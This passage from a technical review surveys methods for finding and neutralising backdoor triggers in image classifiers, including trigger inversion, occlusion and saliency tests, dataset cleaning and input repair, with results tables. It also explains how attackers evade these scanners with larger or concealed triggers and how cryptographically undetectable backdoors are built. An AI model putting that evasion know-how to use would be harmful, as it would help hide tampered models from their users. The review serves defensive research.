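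The mask m and the pattern Δ also interfere with each other. A small change in the pattern affects the image in proportion to m, while a small change in the mask affects it in proportion to Δ − x. The search hardly adjusts the colour where the mask is close to zero, and increasing the mask doesn't help where the colour is wrong. The search can therefore miss the pixels of a real trigger and use faint changes elsewhere instead.

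In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to search a clean CIFAR-10 model for a trigger that would make it classify planes as dogs. The resulting trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most by less than 10%, and had an attack success rate of 66%. The faint changes mattered collectively, because the success rate fell quickly once the researchers had removed all but the strongest 150.

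Their own method has no mask. It gives each colour value of each pixel two variables, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening, and changes the value by

127.5 · (tanh b₊ − tanh b₋)

on a scale of 0 to 255, cutting off results outside that range. The tanh curve is flat at both ends, so a variable tends to settle where it causes either no change or the maximum change. A penalty favours no change. In the plane-to-dog example, this method changed 39 pixels and reached an ASR of 83%.

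The method has six variables per pixel, or 301,056 at 224×224, which is 50% more than Neural Cleanse. It still found smaller triggers in less time, so the number of variables can't be the main obstacle at high resolution.

Tao and colleagues also compared the methods on a standard ImageNet classifier with 224×224 inputs. They gave each method 50 pictures from one class and searched for a trigger that would make the classifier assign them to another class. The table shows the results for pictures of loggerhead turtles, with the ASR measured on unseen pictures.

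| Target class | Neural Cleanse: pixels | ASR | Minutes | Tao and colleagues: pixels | ASR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowbird | 26,032 | 60% | 9.2 | 432 | 72% | 4.4 |
| Robin | 26,094 | 34% | 9.2 | 467 | 60% | 4.1 |
| Grouse | 25,977 | 14% | 9.5 | 675 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Kangaroo | 26,583 | 28% | 9.0 | 822 | 70% | 4.3 |

The target for both methods was an ASR of 90% on the 50 pictures used in the search, so much of what Neural Cleanse found did not carry over to new pictures. Fitting 200,704 values to 50 pictures carries this risk, which grows with resolution unless the defender also collects more pictures. The faint changes were also fragile, and most Neural Cleanse triggers stopped working when the researchers shrank the image to 96% of its size or rotated it by two degrees.

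Much smaller triggers improved detection only slightly. When Tao and colleagues added their optimisation to K-Arm, a scanner based on Neural Cleanse, its accuracy on 300 models from TrojAI rose by two percentage points, from about 90%. The benefit was clearer for a backdoor triggered by slight warping of the image. On four datasets, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models anomaly indices of 1.0 to 1.7, all below the detection threshold, while the new method gave them 2.3 to 3.2.

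### Natural triggers and the outlier test

Tao and colleagues downloaded the ImageNet classifier from the Keras library's public collection and describe it as normally trained. The 822 pixels that make it label turtles as kangaroos are therefore a natural trigger, meaning one that nobody planted. They cover 1.6% of the image, more than the 24×24 patch that Wang, Yao and colleagues planted in their face recogniser.

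Natural triggers can arise from coincidences in clean data. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the model may identify anyone wearing them as that person. The repeated birthday-cake pictures in CC3M probably had a similar effect.

Natural triggers undermine the outlier test because they make harmless classes look more like target classes. Tao and colleagues tested eight pairs of ImageNet classes in detail, and the natural triggers they found had between 432 and 822 pixels. The median is 570 pixels and the MAD is 104. By the Neural Cleanse formula, a trigger would need fewer than about 262 pixels, or roughly a 16×16 square, to count as an outlier. A planted 3×3 patch would have an anomaly index of 3.6, but the target class of a planted 24×24 patch would look like any other class if the search recovered the patch at full size.

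The index also can't exceed median / (1.4826 · MAD), because a mask can't be smaller than zero. This ceiling is 6.8 in the CIFAR-10 example but only 3.7 for the eight ImageNet pairs. If the sizes of the natural triggers varied so much that the ceiling fell below 2, the test could not flag any class, even one with a single-pixel trigger.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because each of those triggers had to fool the model on pictures from just one class. A natural trigger that works on pictures from all 999 other classes would probably be larger. Natural triggers are therefore a bigger problem for a defender who checks pairs of classes, as they may need to if the backdoor works only on, say, stop signs.

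A clean model can also fail the test because one of its classes has an unusually small natural trigger. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) tested Neural Cleanse on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each of two datasets. On traffic signs, it found all the backdoored models, but the published score implies that it also flagged about 47 of the 50 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged about four clean models. A stricter threshold would have separated the two groups on CIFAR-10, where the highest index for a clean model was 2.6 and the lowest for a backdoored one was 23. It would not have separated them on traffic signs, where clean models reached 23.3 and backdoored ones started at 11.6.

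These were small networks with two convolutional layers, and Wang, Yao and colleagues did not have this problem with their deeper traffic-sign model. False positive rates from one type of network may therefore be weak evidence of the rates for another.

A natural trigger is a false positive if the defender wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model. It still matters to a defender deciding whether to deploy the model, because a small pattern that reliably changes the model's answers is a weakness regardless of its origin.

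### When larger triggers are harder to find

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, so an attacker can evade it with a bigger one. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on 32×32 traffic signs by enlarging a white square from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. Above 14×14, or 19% of the image, the recovered mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was about 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. They attribute the difference to the size of the change needed to move images between harmless classes, which tends to be larger in models with many classes.

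In *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained 24 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each patch size from 2×2 to 14×14. Neural Cleanse became much less reliable above 12×12, which is 14% of the image. The usual worry is the opposite, that smaller triggers are harder to detect.

A2P alters clean images just enough to make the model misclassify them, without choosing the wrong class in advance or trying to reconstruct a trigger for each class. In a backdoored model, unusually many of these errors fall into the target class. A2P starts with faint changes to the whole image, then repeatedly halves the number of pixels it may change and strengthens the changes to compensate, so it can imitate both blended and patch triggers. At every patch size, it found at least 15 of the 24 backdoored models.

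A2P also outperformed Neural Cleanse on Tiny-ImageNet models with large patches, finding 48% of them compared with 18%. With small patches, A2P found 73% and Neural Cleanse found 63%. Both rates were lower than on CIFAR-10, where the methods found 97% and 90% of the models with small patches. Resolution may not be the cause of the drop, because Tiny-ImageNet also has far more classes. The researchers used a different detection threshold for A2P on each dataset, from 3.5 to 10, and a defender with a single suspect model may not know which to choose.

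A2P stops halving when fewer than 3% of the pixels remain. In a 32×32 image that leaves 16 pixels, close to the size of a small patch, but in a 224×224 image it leaves 784. Seven more halvings would leave about six pixels, so adapting the method to tiny triggers in larger images would require few extra stages, although nobody has shown that it would still work.

### When a tiny trigger escapes the search

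A nine-pixel trigger would stand out clearly in the outlier test, but only if the search finds it. At 224×224, only nine of the 50,176 mask values matter. If the model responds only when most of those pixels have the right colour, changing one of them slightly may give the optimiser almost no signal.

Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), tested this with two backdoored ImageNet classifiers, one triggered by a nine-pixel pattern and the other by a single pixel. They gave each inversion method the correct target class and one clean picture. The table shows how often the recovered trigger then worked on other pictures.

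| Trigger | Nine-pixel backdoor | One-pixel backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own | 99.3% | 79.7% |
| Recovered by Neural Cleanse | 0% | 0% |
| Recovered by the method of Tao and colleagues | 30.8% | 43.2% |
| Recovered by plain optimisation, without a mask | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Recovered by SmoothInv | 99.5% | 99.5% |

SmoothInv, the method that Sun and Kolter propose, makes 40 copies of the picture, adds different random noise δᵢ to each and averages the model's predictions. It then looks for a change p that minimises

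−log [ (1/40) · Σ Fₜ(x + p + δᵢ) ]

where Fₜ is the probability of the target class. The L2 norm of p must not exceed a set limit. Without the noise, an optimiser can exploit tiny irregularities in the model that affect only this one picture. The averaging smooths these out, whereas the trigger usually still works in noisy pictures, so the optimiser moves towards it. For both models, the recovered pattern appeared in the top left corner, where the attacker's trigger was.

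Plain optimisation succeeded, which suggests that a tiny trigger isn't inherently hard to find at 224×224. This method also had only one picture to work with, so the shortage of pictures alone doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse failed. Neural Cleanse's mask and size penalty may well be to blame. But the comparison favours methods with an L2 limit, which could change any number of pixels. Their limits of 5 and 10 were also well above the L2 norms of the attacker's triggers (about 3.1 and 1.0). Sun and Kolter did not test whether Neural Cleanse would have found these triggers with more pictures.

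Because SmoothInv uses a fixed L2 limit, the defender can't identify the target class by the size of the trigger. Instead, the defender uses one image to create a perturbation p for each class, then tries it on other images. In the only four models tested, p transferred well only when it was created for the target class. Sun and Kolter leave a full test of detection to future work.

Using a single picture saves data but not necessarily computation. The main experiments used 40 noisy copies, 400 optimisation steps and eight combinations of settings, or 128,000 passes through the model for each class. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, each search took about 50,000 passes (1,000 rounds over 50 pictures).

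### Reducing the cost of the search

Running Neural Cleanse on 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 150 hours on one graphics processor, at 9 minutes per class. Checking all 999,000 ordered pairs of classes would take about 7.6 years even with the faster method, which needs 4 minutes per pair.

Higher resolution lengthens the trigger search mainly by slowing every pass through the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for a face recogniser with 55×47-pixel inputs. For a 224×224 model with 2,622 classes, they report up to 17 days in total, or about 9 minutes per class. The larger images had 19 times as many pixels and the search took up to 38 times as long per class, but the network was also deeper.

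Stopping most searches early saves computing time. After about ten rounds, the target class was already among those with the smallest masks, so the search was completed only for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal range. For the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, this reduced the total time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours, and the method still found the target. However, stopping early could miss triggers that take longer to emerge, possibly including tiny ones.

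Harikumar and colleagues avoid the loop over classes altogether. Their method looks for a patch that makes the model's predictions for all images as similar as possible, without specifying what the prediction should be. For images j and k with the patch added, it minimises

Σ ‖f(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ₖ)‖₂ + λ · Σ α

where the first sum covers all pairs of images and α is the opacity of each pixel in the patch. To judge the result, the defender adds the recovered patch to many images and calculates the entropy of the predicted classes. If nearly every image goes to one class, the entropy is close to zero.

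The threshold follows from the lowest ASR that the defender considers a working backdoor. Suppose it is 99%. Entropy is then highest if the other 1% of images are spread evenly over the remaining C − 1 classes, which gives

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ (0.01 / (C − 1))

The threshold is 0.11 for ten classes, 0.13 for the 43 traffic-sign classes and 0.18 for 1,000 classes, so it hardly changes with the number of classes. It doesn't depend on trigger size. Clean models scored at least 2.5 and backdoored ones at most 0.011, so the method classified all 100 models correctly on each dataset, with patches from 2×2 to 8×8.

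Scanning ten traffic-sign models took about two hours, compared with more than nine for Neural Cleanse. The speedup was less than fivefold, even though the models had 43 classes, because each search took longer than in Neural Cleanse. It should be greater with 1,000 classes.

The method also optimises only a square as large as the biggest patch the defender expects, so the number of values to search doesn't grow with resolution. With a 16×16 limit, there are 1,024 values whether the image is 32 or 1,024 pixels wide. This assumes the attacker trained the trigger to work anywhere in the image, as in these experiments. If the trigger works only in one corner, the defender also has to find the right position. All the test images were 32×32, so the results don't show whether the method can find a 2×2 patch in a large photograph.

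### Detecting a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger

A defender who only needs to know whether a model has a backdoor can skip reconstructing the trigger. *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) describes TRIGS, which creates two synthetic images for each class, one that minimises the model's score for that class and one that maximises it. The trigger tends to leave traces in these images, and a second network learns to recognise the traces by comparing clean models with backdoored ones.

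TRIGS was tested on vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with 32×32 triggers placed at random positions in 1% of the training images. Its AUC was 0.94, while K-Arm's was 0.50, no better than guessing. This is some of the best evidence for detection at 224×224 resolution, but the triggers covered 2% of the image, over a hundred times the area of a 3×3 patch.

TRIGS also shifts much of the work to preparation. The second network learned from 1,000 ImageNet models, half of them backdoored. These models and the 200 used for testing all started from the same public weights and had only one further round of training. A model with different origins could be much harder to judge. In experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9 when the suspect models had a different architecture from those used for preparation. When the architectures matched, about 250 models were enough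 for preparation.

With 1,000 classes and 224×224 inputs, the 2,000 synthetic images contain 301 million values. Hussein and colleagues can reduce these to statistics for each pixel position, which take up the same space for any number of classes, but on ImageNet this lowered the AUC to 0.84.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the backdoor in the model's weights and features instead of the input pixels. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to increase the model's errors on clean images. In a clean model these errors are spread over many classes, but in a backdoored one they tend to fall into the target class.

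To strengthen this effect, the defender also learns a mask m over the features g(x) by minimising

L(g(x) ⊙ m) − L(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)) + λ · |m|

where L is the loss on the correct labels and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. This separates the features that support correct predictions from the rest. The defender then keeps only the rest, which should include the features that respond to the trigger, and checks whether the altered model assigns most images to one class.

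BAN's feature mask doesn't grow with the image, so resolution mainly affects how long each pass takes. On CIFAR-10, BAN was 1.37 times as fast as BTI-DBF, an earlier method that also works on features. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it was 5.11 times as fast.

Moving the search from pixels to features can make simple patches harder to detect. Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF can miss the plain patch trigger from *BadNets*, because the trigger's features differ little from those of clean images. BTI-DBF also lacked a penalty on the size of its feature mask, so the mask could expand to include every feature and leave none to identify as the backdoor. Adding the penalty fixed the problem in their tests.

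Object detectors also complicate inversion because they predict many boxes per image, and a trigger may affect only the boxes near it. An optimiser that treats all boxes equally wastes computation on those the trigger can't change. On the object detectors in round 13 of TrojAI, an inversion method adapted to this task had an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for a baseline.

More recent methods also try to work with less access to the model or its data. Popovic and colleagues proposed a search in 2025 that starts from templates for common types of trigger and keeps the candidates that raise the ASR, while head random probing skips the pixel search. The final TrojAI report, from 2026, covers both trigger inversion and the analysis of a model's weights, and it treats natural triggers as a practical problem for detectors. Inversion is one of several ways to check a model, and at high resolution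 it often takes the most computation.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better optimisation cannot solve the detection problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model outputs the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. A defender who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This holds for any classifier, as long as secure signatures exist and the defender has realistic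 computing power.

The signature depends on the rest of the input, so each image needs a different change. Neural Cleanse and its successors search for a single change that works on many images, which may not exist here.

A defender who can read the weights might notice the hidden check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a narrower result for this case, which covers models that train only their last layer on top of randomly chosen features. The attacker draws the features in a way that hides a backdoor, and no efficient test can tell them from honestly drawn ones, even with full access to the model and its training data. The proof assumes that a problem used in some modern encryption is hard to solve. They have a similar result for networks with one hidden layer and random weights.

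In all these constructions, the attacker controls how the model is built. The proofs don't cover an attacker who only adds stamped pictures to somebody else's dataset, or an ordinary deep network that has learned to respond to a white square. They also don't cover the effect of image resolution. A scan that finds no trigger is evidence against the kinds of backdoor it can detect, but it can't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean.

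## Locating and removing small patches in single images

A defender who has a triggered image can skip trigger inversion and look for the part of the image that determines the model's answer. This works on both training images and images submitted to a deployed model.

### Covering one window at a time

In the occlusion test, the defender slides a plain box across an image, runs the model at each position and notes where the prediction changes. Suppose a photograph of a truck carries the white square and the model classifies it as a bird. The prediction stays "bird" when the box covers the wheels, because the square still determines it, and changes to "truck" when the box covers the square.

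An 8×8 box that moves 4 pixels at a time has 7 × 7 = 49 positions in a 32×32 image and 55 × 55 = 3,025 in a 224×224 one. Each pass also takes about 49 times as much computation at the larger size, so the total work increases about 3,000-fold. The total work grows roughly with the square of the pixel count.

Widening the box with the image avoids this growth. At 224×224, a 56×56 box that moves 28 pixels at a time needs only 49 passes, and every patch up to 29 pixels wide fits completely inside the box in at least one position. The box can be far bigger than a 3×3 trigger because covering the trigger is enough to disable it. It hides 6.25% of the image, the same share as an 8×8 box at 32×32. When the box scales this way, the total computation grows only in proportion to the pixel count, but the defender learns the trigger's location less precisely.

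Coarse-to-fine search needs even fewer passes. The defender covers each quarter of the image in turn, picks the quarter that changed the prediction and divides it again. Getting from 224 pixels down to 7 takes five rounds of four passes, whereas Cognitive Distillation takes 100 optimisation steps per image. But covering a quarter of the image changes the prediction for many clean images too. If a patch lies on the border between two quarters, no box covers it completely, and the search fails if the uncovered part still activates the backdoor. Overlapping boxes solve this but require more passes.

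If covering part of an image changes the model's prediction, that alone is weak evidence of a trigger. Covering a real bird's head may also change the prediction, and a white box could activate a backdoor that responds to white squares. The defender needs a second test to tell a trigger from an ordinary part of the image that the model relies on.

### Saliency maps and SentiNet

A saliency map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, without covering anything. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from the last convolutional layer of the network. This layer consists of small grids Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score yᶜ of the predicted class depends on each grid, averages this over the grid's Z cells and adds up the weighted grids:

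αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Computing the heatmap takes one pass through the model and one gradient calculation, regardless of how many positions the trigger could occupy. But the heatmap is only as fine as the model's feature grid. A standard ResNet with 224×224 inputs has a 7×7 grid, so each cell represents 32×32 pixels, and a 3×3 patch fills less than 1% of a cell. Higher input resolution adds cells but leaves each one at 32×32 pixels, so it doesn't make the patch's location less precise in pixels.

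*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) combines Grad-CAM with a test on other images. It first splits the suspect image into segments, runs the model on each and records the two most confident classes other than the one predicted for the whole image. It then makes a heatmap for the predicted class and subtracts the areas that also support the other two. In a portrait with a trigger, for example, this can remove the face from the heatmap and leave the trigger.

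SentiNet overlays the remaining region on 100 clean images and counts how many the model assigns to the suspect image's class. A trigger changes most of the predictions, while the wheel of a truck changes few. A large region can change predictions just by hiding the clean images' content, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region. If the model's confidence stays high despite the noise, hiding that area can't explain the changed predictions. The defender uses clean images to learn the normal range of both measurements and flags any image outside it.

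On a face recogniser with a backdoor, SentiNet detected 365 of the 368 images whose trigger worked and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean images. It did worse on a road-sign detector trained on poisoned data, where it detected 114 of 134 triggered images (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute the errors to a coarser heatmap (12×12 instead of 16×16), which probably made the extracted regions include parts of the sign. They did not test this by changing the grid alone. A tiny trigger would make the problem worse, because more of the extracted region would be ordinary content.

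SentiNet's time per image is uncertain. Chou and colleagues estimate 2.5 seconds, including two seconds to split the image into segments. Their estimate assumes that running the model takes at most 0.1 seconds, but their own software took about 2.5 seconds for that step, which brings the total to nearly five. A later paper, *Februus*, gives 23.3 seconds.

### Repairing every image with Februus

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) dropped the second test in *Februus*. Their method removes the most influential region from every image, fills the hole with plausible content and gives the repaired image to the model. They had in mind systems such as self-driving cars, which can't simply reject a suspicious picture of a road sign.

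Februus finds the region with Grad-CAM. To decide how much to remove, the defender tries different thresholds on clean test images and picks the one that removes the most while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. A generative network then fills in the removed region. During its training, two other networks learn to distinguish its output from real photographs, one using the whole image and the other using the filled area. This training requires clean images but no labels. Removing the region without filling it in would reduce accuracy by up to 10%.

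On four backdoored models, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to at most 0.25%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. One of the models classified Belgian traffic signs at 224×224, with a 32×32 trigger. Februus took 6 to 8 milliseconds per image for this model and two others, and 30 milliseconds for a face recogniser with a larger network. Higher resolution therefore did little to slow it down in these tests.

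But the 32×32 trigger covered 2% of the image, far more than a 3×3 patch would. When a trigger covered a quarter of a traffic sign image, the ASR after repair was only 1.9%, but accuracy on those images fell to 81% because so much of the sign was missing. Februus also worked less well when the trigger affected only some people in a face dataset, leaving an ASR of 15%.

An attacker who controls training could teach the model to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. When Doan and colleagues tried this, strong concealment reduced both the model's accuracy and the attack success rate. The model's average confidence also fell below 20%, which could alert the defender.

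The owner of a dataset could look for poisoned training images by applying the same repair and checking which predictions change. The prediction for a clean image could also change if the removed region contained most of the object, so any image whose prediction changes would still need a test like SentiNet's.

### Searching an unlabelled dataset with PatchSearch

SentiNet and Februus assume a classifier with named classes. Many current vision models learn from unlabelled images, by learning to produce similar features for differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same picture. Someone else later trains a small classifier on these features. An attacker can poison the unlabelled dataset by pasting a trigger on pictures of Rottweilers, for example, so that the model associates the trigger with that breed.

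Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, developed PatchSearch to find these pictures without labels or trusted images. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the untrusted dataset and group the images into 1,000 clusters by their features. The clusters take the place of classes.
2. Pick two images from each cluster. In each image, use Grad-CAM to find the 60×60 window that contributed most to its cluster assignment.
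3. Paste the window on 1,000 other images and count how many of them move to the first image's cluster. This count is the image's poison score.
4. Discard the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with the rest until none remain.
5. Take the windows from the 20 highest-scoring images, paste them on random pictures and train a small classifier to recognise the result. Remove every image in the dataset that this classifier flags.

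PatchSearch scores 2,000 images in the first round and three-quarters as many in each later round as in the previous one, so the total is about 2,000 / (1 − 0.75) = 8,000. That is 6% of ImageNet-100, the dataset of 127,000 photographs in 100 categories that Tejankar and colleagues used. At 1,000 test images per window, the search takes about 8 million passes, or 63 for each image in the dataset, whereas the occlusion test with an 8×8 box would take 3,025 per image. With four graphics processors, PatchSearch took 1.5 hours, compared with about 16 hours to train the model.

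The trigger was 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the image, at varying positions. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned either about 650 images (0.5% of the dataset, or half of one category) or twice as many. PatchSearch found 98 to 99% of the poisoned images, and 48 to 60% of the images it removed were poisoned. It therefore discarded fewer than 1% of the clean images. After retraining on the remaining images, the attack success rate fell from 34–51% to at most 1.5%.

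When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean dataset, it removed about 6,000 images, or 5%. The classifier in the last step always learns from the 20 highest-scoring windows, even if they show only ordinary objects. A long list of removed images therefore doesn't prove that a dataset was poisoned, so the defender has to look at the top-ranked windows.

PatchSearch also depends on how well the model has learned the backdoor. One combination of network and training method had an attack success rate of only 14%. Just over half of the 20 highest-scoring images for that model were poisoned, compared with at least 96% for the other models. In this case, the researchers cleaned the dataset with a model that had learned the trigger better.

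Trigger size matters because the defender has to choose the width of the window. Tejankar and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 200 pixels and got the best results near 50, the trigger's actual width. A defender doesn't know this width in advance. However, most images get similar scores when the window is the wrong size, so they recommend the width at which the scores vary most relative to their average. This was also the most accurate width in each of their tests.

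The other PatchSearch experiments used triggers of 75×75 and 100×100 pixels, and of 8×8 pixels on 32×32 CIFAR-10 images, where the trigger covers 6% of the area. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, removing the most suspicious tenth of the clusters removed every poisoned image. These results show that PatchSearch can work at both resolutions when the trigger covers about the same share of the image. None of these experiments tested a nine-pixel trigger in a large photograph.

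### Weakening a trigger without finding it

If the search misses a trigger, a defender can still try to stop it from working. ShrinkPad, which Yiming Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, shrinks each image by a few pixels, then pads it back to its original size by adding a border that leaves the picture in a random position. This moves the trigger and blends its pixels with their neighbours, so a model that learned an exact pattern in one corner may not recognise it.

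A defender has to remove more pixels from a larger image to shrink it by the same proportion. Shrinking a 32×32 image by 4 pixels in each dimension reduces its width by an eighth and allows 25 positions for the smaller image within the original frame. In a 224×224 image, 4 pixels are less than 2% of the width. Shrinking it by an eighth requires removing 28 pixels, which allows 841 positions.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compared its own method with ShrinkPad on ten-class datasets. ShrinkPad reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the simple patch attack from *BadNets* from 97% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 8% on 256×256 photographs, but clean accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on the photographs. Against an attack that simulates a physical patch, ShrinkPad still worked on CIFAR-10 but left an ASR of 76% on the larger photographs. An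 attacker can also prepare for ShrinkPad by shrinking and shifting the triggered training images in the same way.

Masked autoencoders can replace the trigger with ordinary content. These networks learn to fill in hidden blocks of an image, usually 16×16 pixels each, from the visible ones. A defender could make four copies of an image, hide a different quarter of the blocks in each, and have the network fill them in, so that every block is restored once. In 2023, Tao Sun and colleagues described a defence that restores many randomly masked copies, scores each block by how the image and the classifier's prediction change, and repaints the most suspicious blocks.

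A 3×3 patch at a random position fits inside one 16×16 block 77% of the time. Otherwise it spans two or four blocks, and a network given part of the trigger may reconstruct the rest. Restoration can also blur fine details that the model needs to distinguish similar classes.

Cropping removes a patch most reliably when the patch is near the edge of the image. If a defender classifies several random 192×192 crops of a 224×224 image and takes the most common answer, only one of the 1,089 possible crops contains the whole of a 3×3 patch in the corner, whereas all of them contain a patch in the centre. Shuffling the blocks of an image moves the trigger and breaks up the shape of the object, but a small patch usually stays intact inside its block, so shuffling may be more useful for detecting triggers than for removing them. A picture that the model still classifies as a bird after shuffling is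 worth checking for a trigger, although some ordinary images are recognisable by texture alone.

Changing the training procedure can weaken triggers before the model learns them. CutMix pastes a random crop from one training image into another and adjusts the loss to reflect the mixture. Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix, a version that doesn't need labels. In four settings, it reduced attack success rates from 14–51% to 2.5–8.8%. Adding PatchSearch brought them below 1%.

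To find out why i-CutMix works, they trained more models with parts of it changed. The table gives the results for one target category, with ASRs calculated from the published error counts.

| Change to the training images | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| i-CutMix | 5.4% |
| Crops from other images, without the adjusted loss | 2.1% |
| Black boxes | 26.9% |
| Boxes of random noise | 29.9% |

Covering part of the image had almost no effect, so the content of the crops must matter. Tejankar and colleagues believe that the crops force the model to rely on the whole picture instead of small details. As evidence, they measured how easily small regions of clean images could change which cluster other images fell into. In models trained on clean data, i-CutMix reduced this effect by 45% and 71%, which suggests that it also weakens natural triggers. But the crops may also carry the attacker's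 trigger into pictures of other things, which would directly weaken its link to the target category. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only the 50×50 trigger.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences applied while a model is in use add delay and false positives, and that triggers built to survive transformations can evade these defences.

### TRIM and 3×3 triggers in larger photographs

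Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy released TRIM as a preprint in September 2026. It is one of the few methods tested on 3×3 triggers in photographs larger than 224×224. The defender needs no training data or clean images and sees only the model's predictions.

TRIM is an occlusion test that follows the outlines of objects instead of a grid. It divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines whatever lies at each of many points across the image. It ignores regions larger than a quarter of the image, since these probably show the main object or the background. It then repaints each remaining region separately and reruns the model being tested. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the marked regions in the original image and uses the model's new prediction.

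To avoid repeating work, TRIM stores the features z of every region it has tested. For a new region i, it calculates the similarity to each stored region j as

exp(−γ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier verdict. After 1,000 images, it had to repaint only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

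The table shows attack success rates without a defence, with ShrinkPad and with TRIM. The CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 224×224 and the ImageNet-10 images were resized to 256×256. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a trigger size of 3×3 pixels for all five attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | ShrinkPad | TRIM | ImageNet-10, no defence | ShrinkPad | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 97.17% | 7.42% | 3.30% | 96.03% | 8.43% | 5.98% |
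| Blended | 100% | 7.10% | 6.13% | 99.97% | 19.50% | 6.12% |
| Simulated physical patch | 99.99% | 10.13% | 4.70% | 88.64% | 76.15% | 5.18% |
| Clean-label | 99.01% | 9.13% | 1.16% | 97.16% | 77.78% | 2.10% |
| Dynamic | 93.53% | 10.34% | 3.56% | 10.46% | 10.11% | 5.90% |

For the *BadNets* patch, clean accuracy fell from 91.29% to 87.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.12% to 78.68% on ImageNet-10. TRIM was less effective against triggers that differ from image to image, leaving an attack success rate of 16% on CIFAR-10. It can also miss one of two triggers in the same image, because repainting the weaker one doesn't change the prediction while the stronger one remains.

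The dynamic attack, which varies the trigger's appearance or position, barely worked on ImageNet-10. Its ASR of 10.46% is about chance for ten classes, so that row can't be used to judge TRIM. Without it, TRIM's average result is slightly better, lowering the ASR from 95.5% to 4.8%.

For a method that works region by region, the amount of computation depends mainly on how much the picture contains. With a size limit of 20% of the image, TRIM examined about 51 regions per ImageNet-10 image but only about 4 per CIFAR-10 image. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images had 77% as many pixels as the ImageNet-10 images, so pixel count can't explain this thirteenfold difference. Enlarging a small photograph adds no objects or textures for SAM to outline.

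The ASRs are harder to compare between the datasets because TRIM used a different repainting method on each. For CIFAR-10 it used a simple algorithm that fills each hole from neighbouring pixels, and for ImageNet-10 it used Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. The slightly higher ASR and greater loss of accuracy on ImageNet-10 could come from the repainting method, the pictures or the resolution.

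It is also unclear how TRIM found nine-pixel triggers in the larger photographs. It discards very small regions, and the smallest size cutoff in its sensitivity tests is 32 pixels. It also discards regions that lie mostly inside another region, as a patch on a large object would. SAM might not outline the patch at all. With a grid of 32 points per side, the points in a 256×256 image are 8 pixels apart, so a randomly placed 3×3 patch contains one only 14% of the time. The CIFAR-10 images avoid these problems if the trigger was added before they were enlarged, because it then grew to 21×21 pixels.

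TRIM may have removed the nine pixels as part of a larger region, or the triggers may have been larger than stated at the final resolution. The preprint doesn't explain this, and the sensitivity tests don't help because they used a 24×24 trigger. Until somebody repeats the experiment and reports which regions TRIM removed, the ImageNet-10 results are weak evidence that segmentation can isolate a nine-pixel mark.

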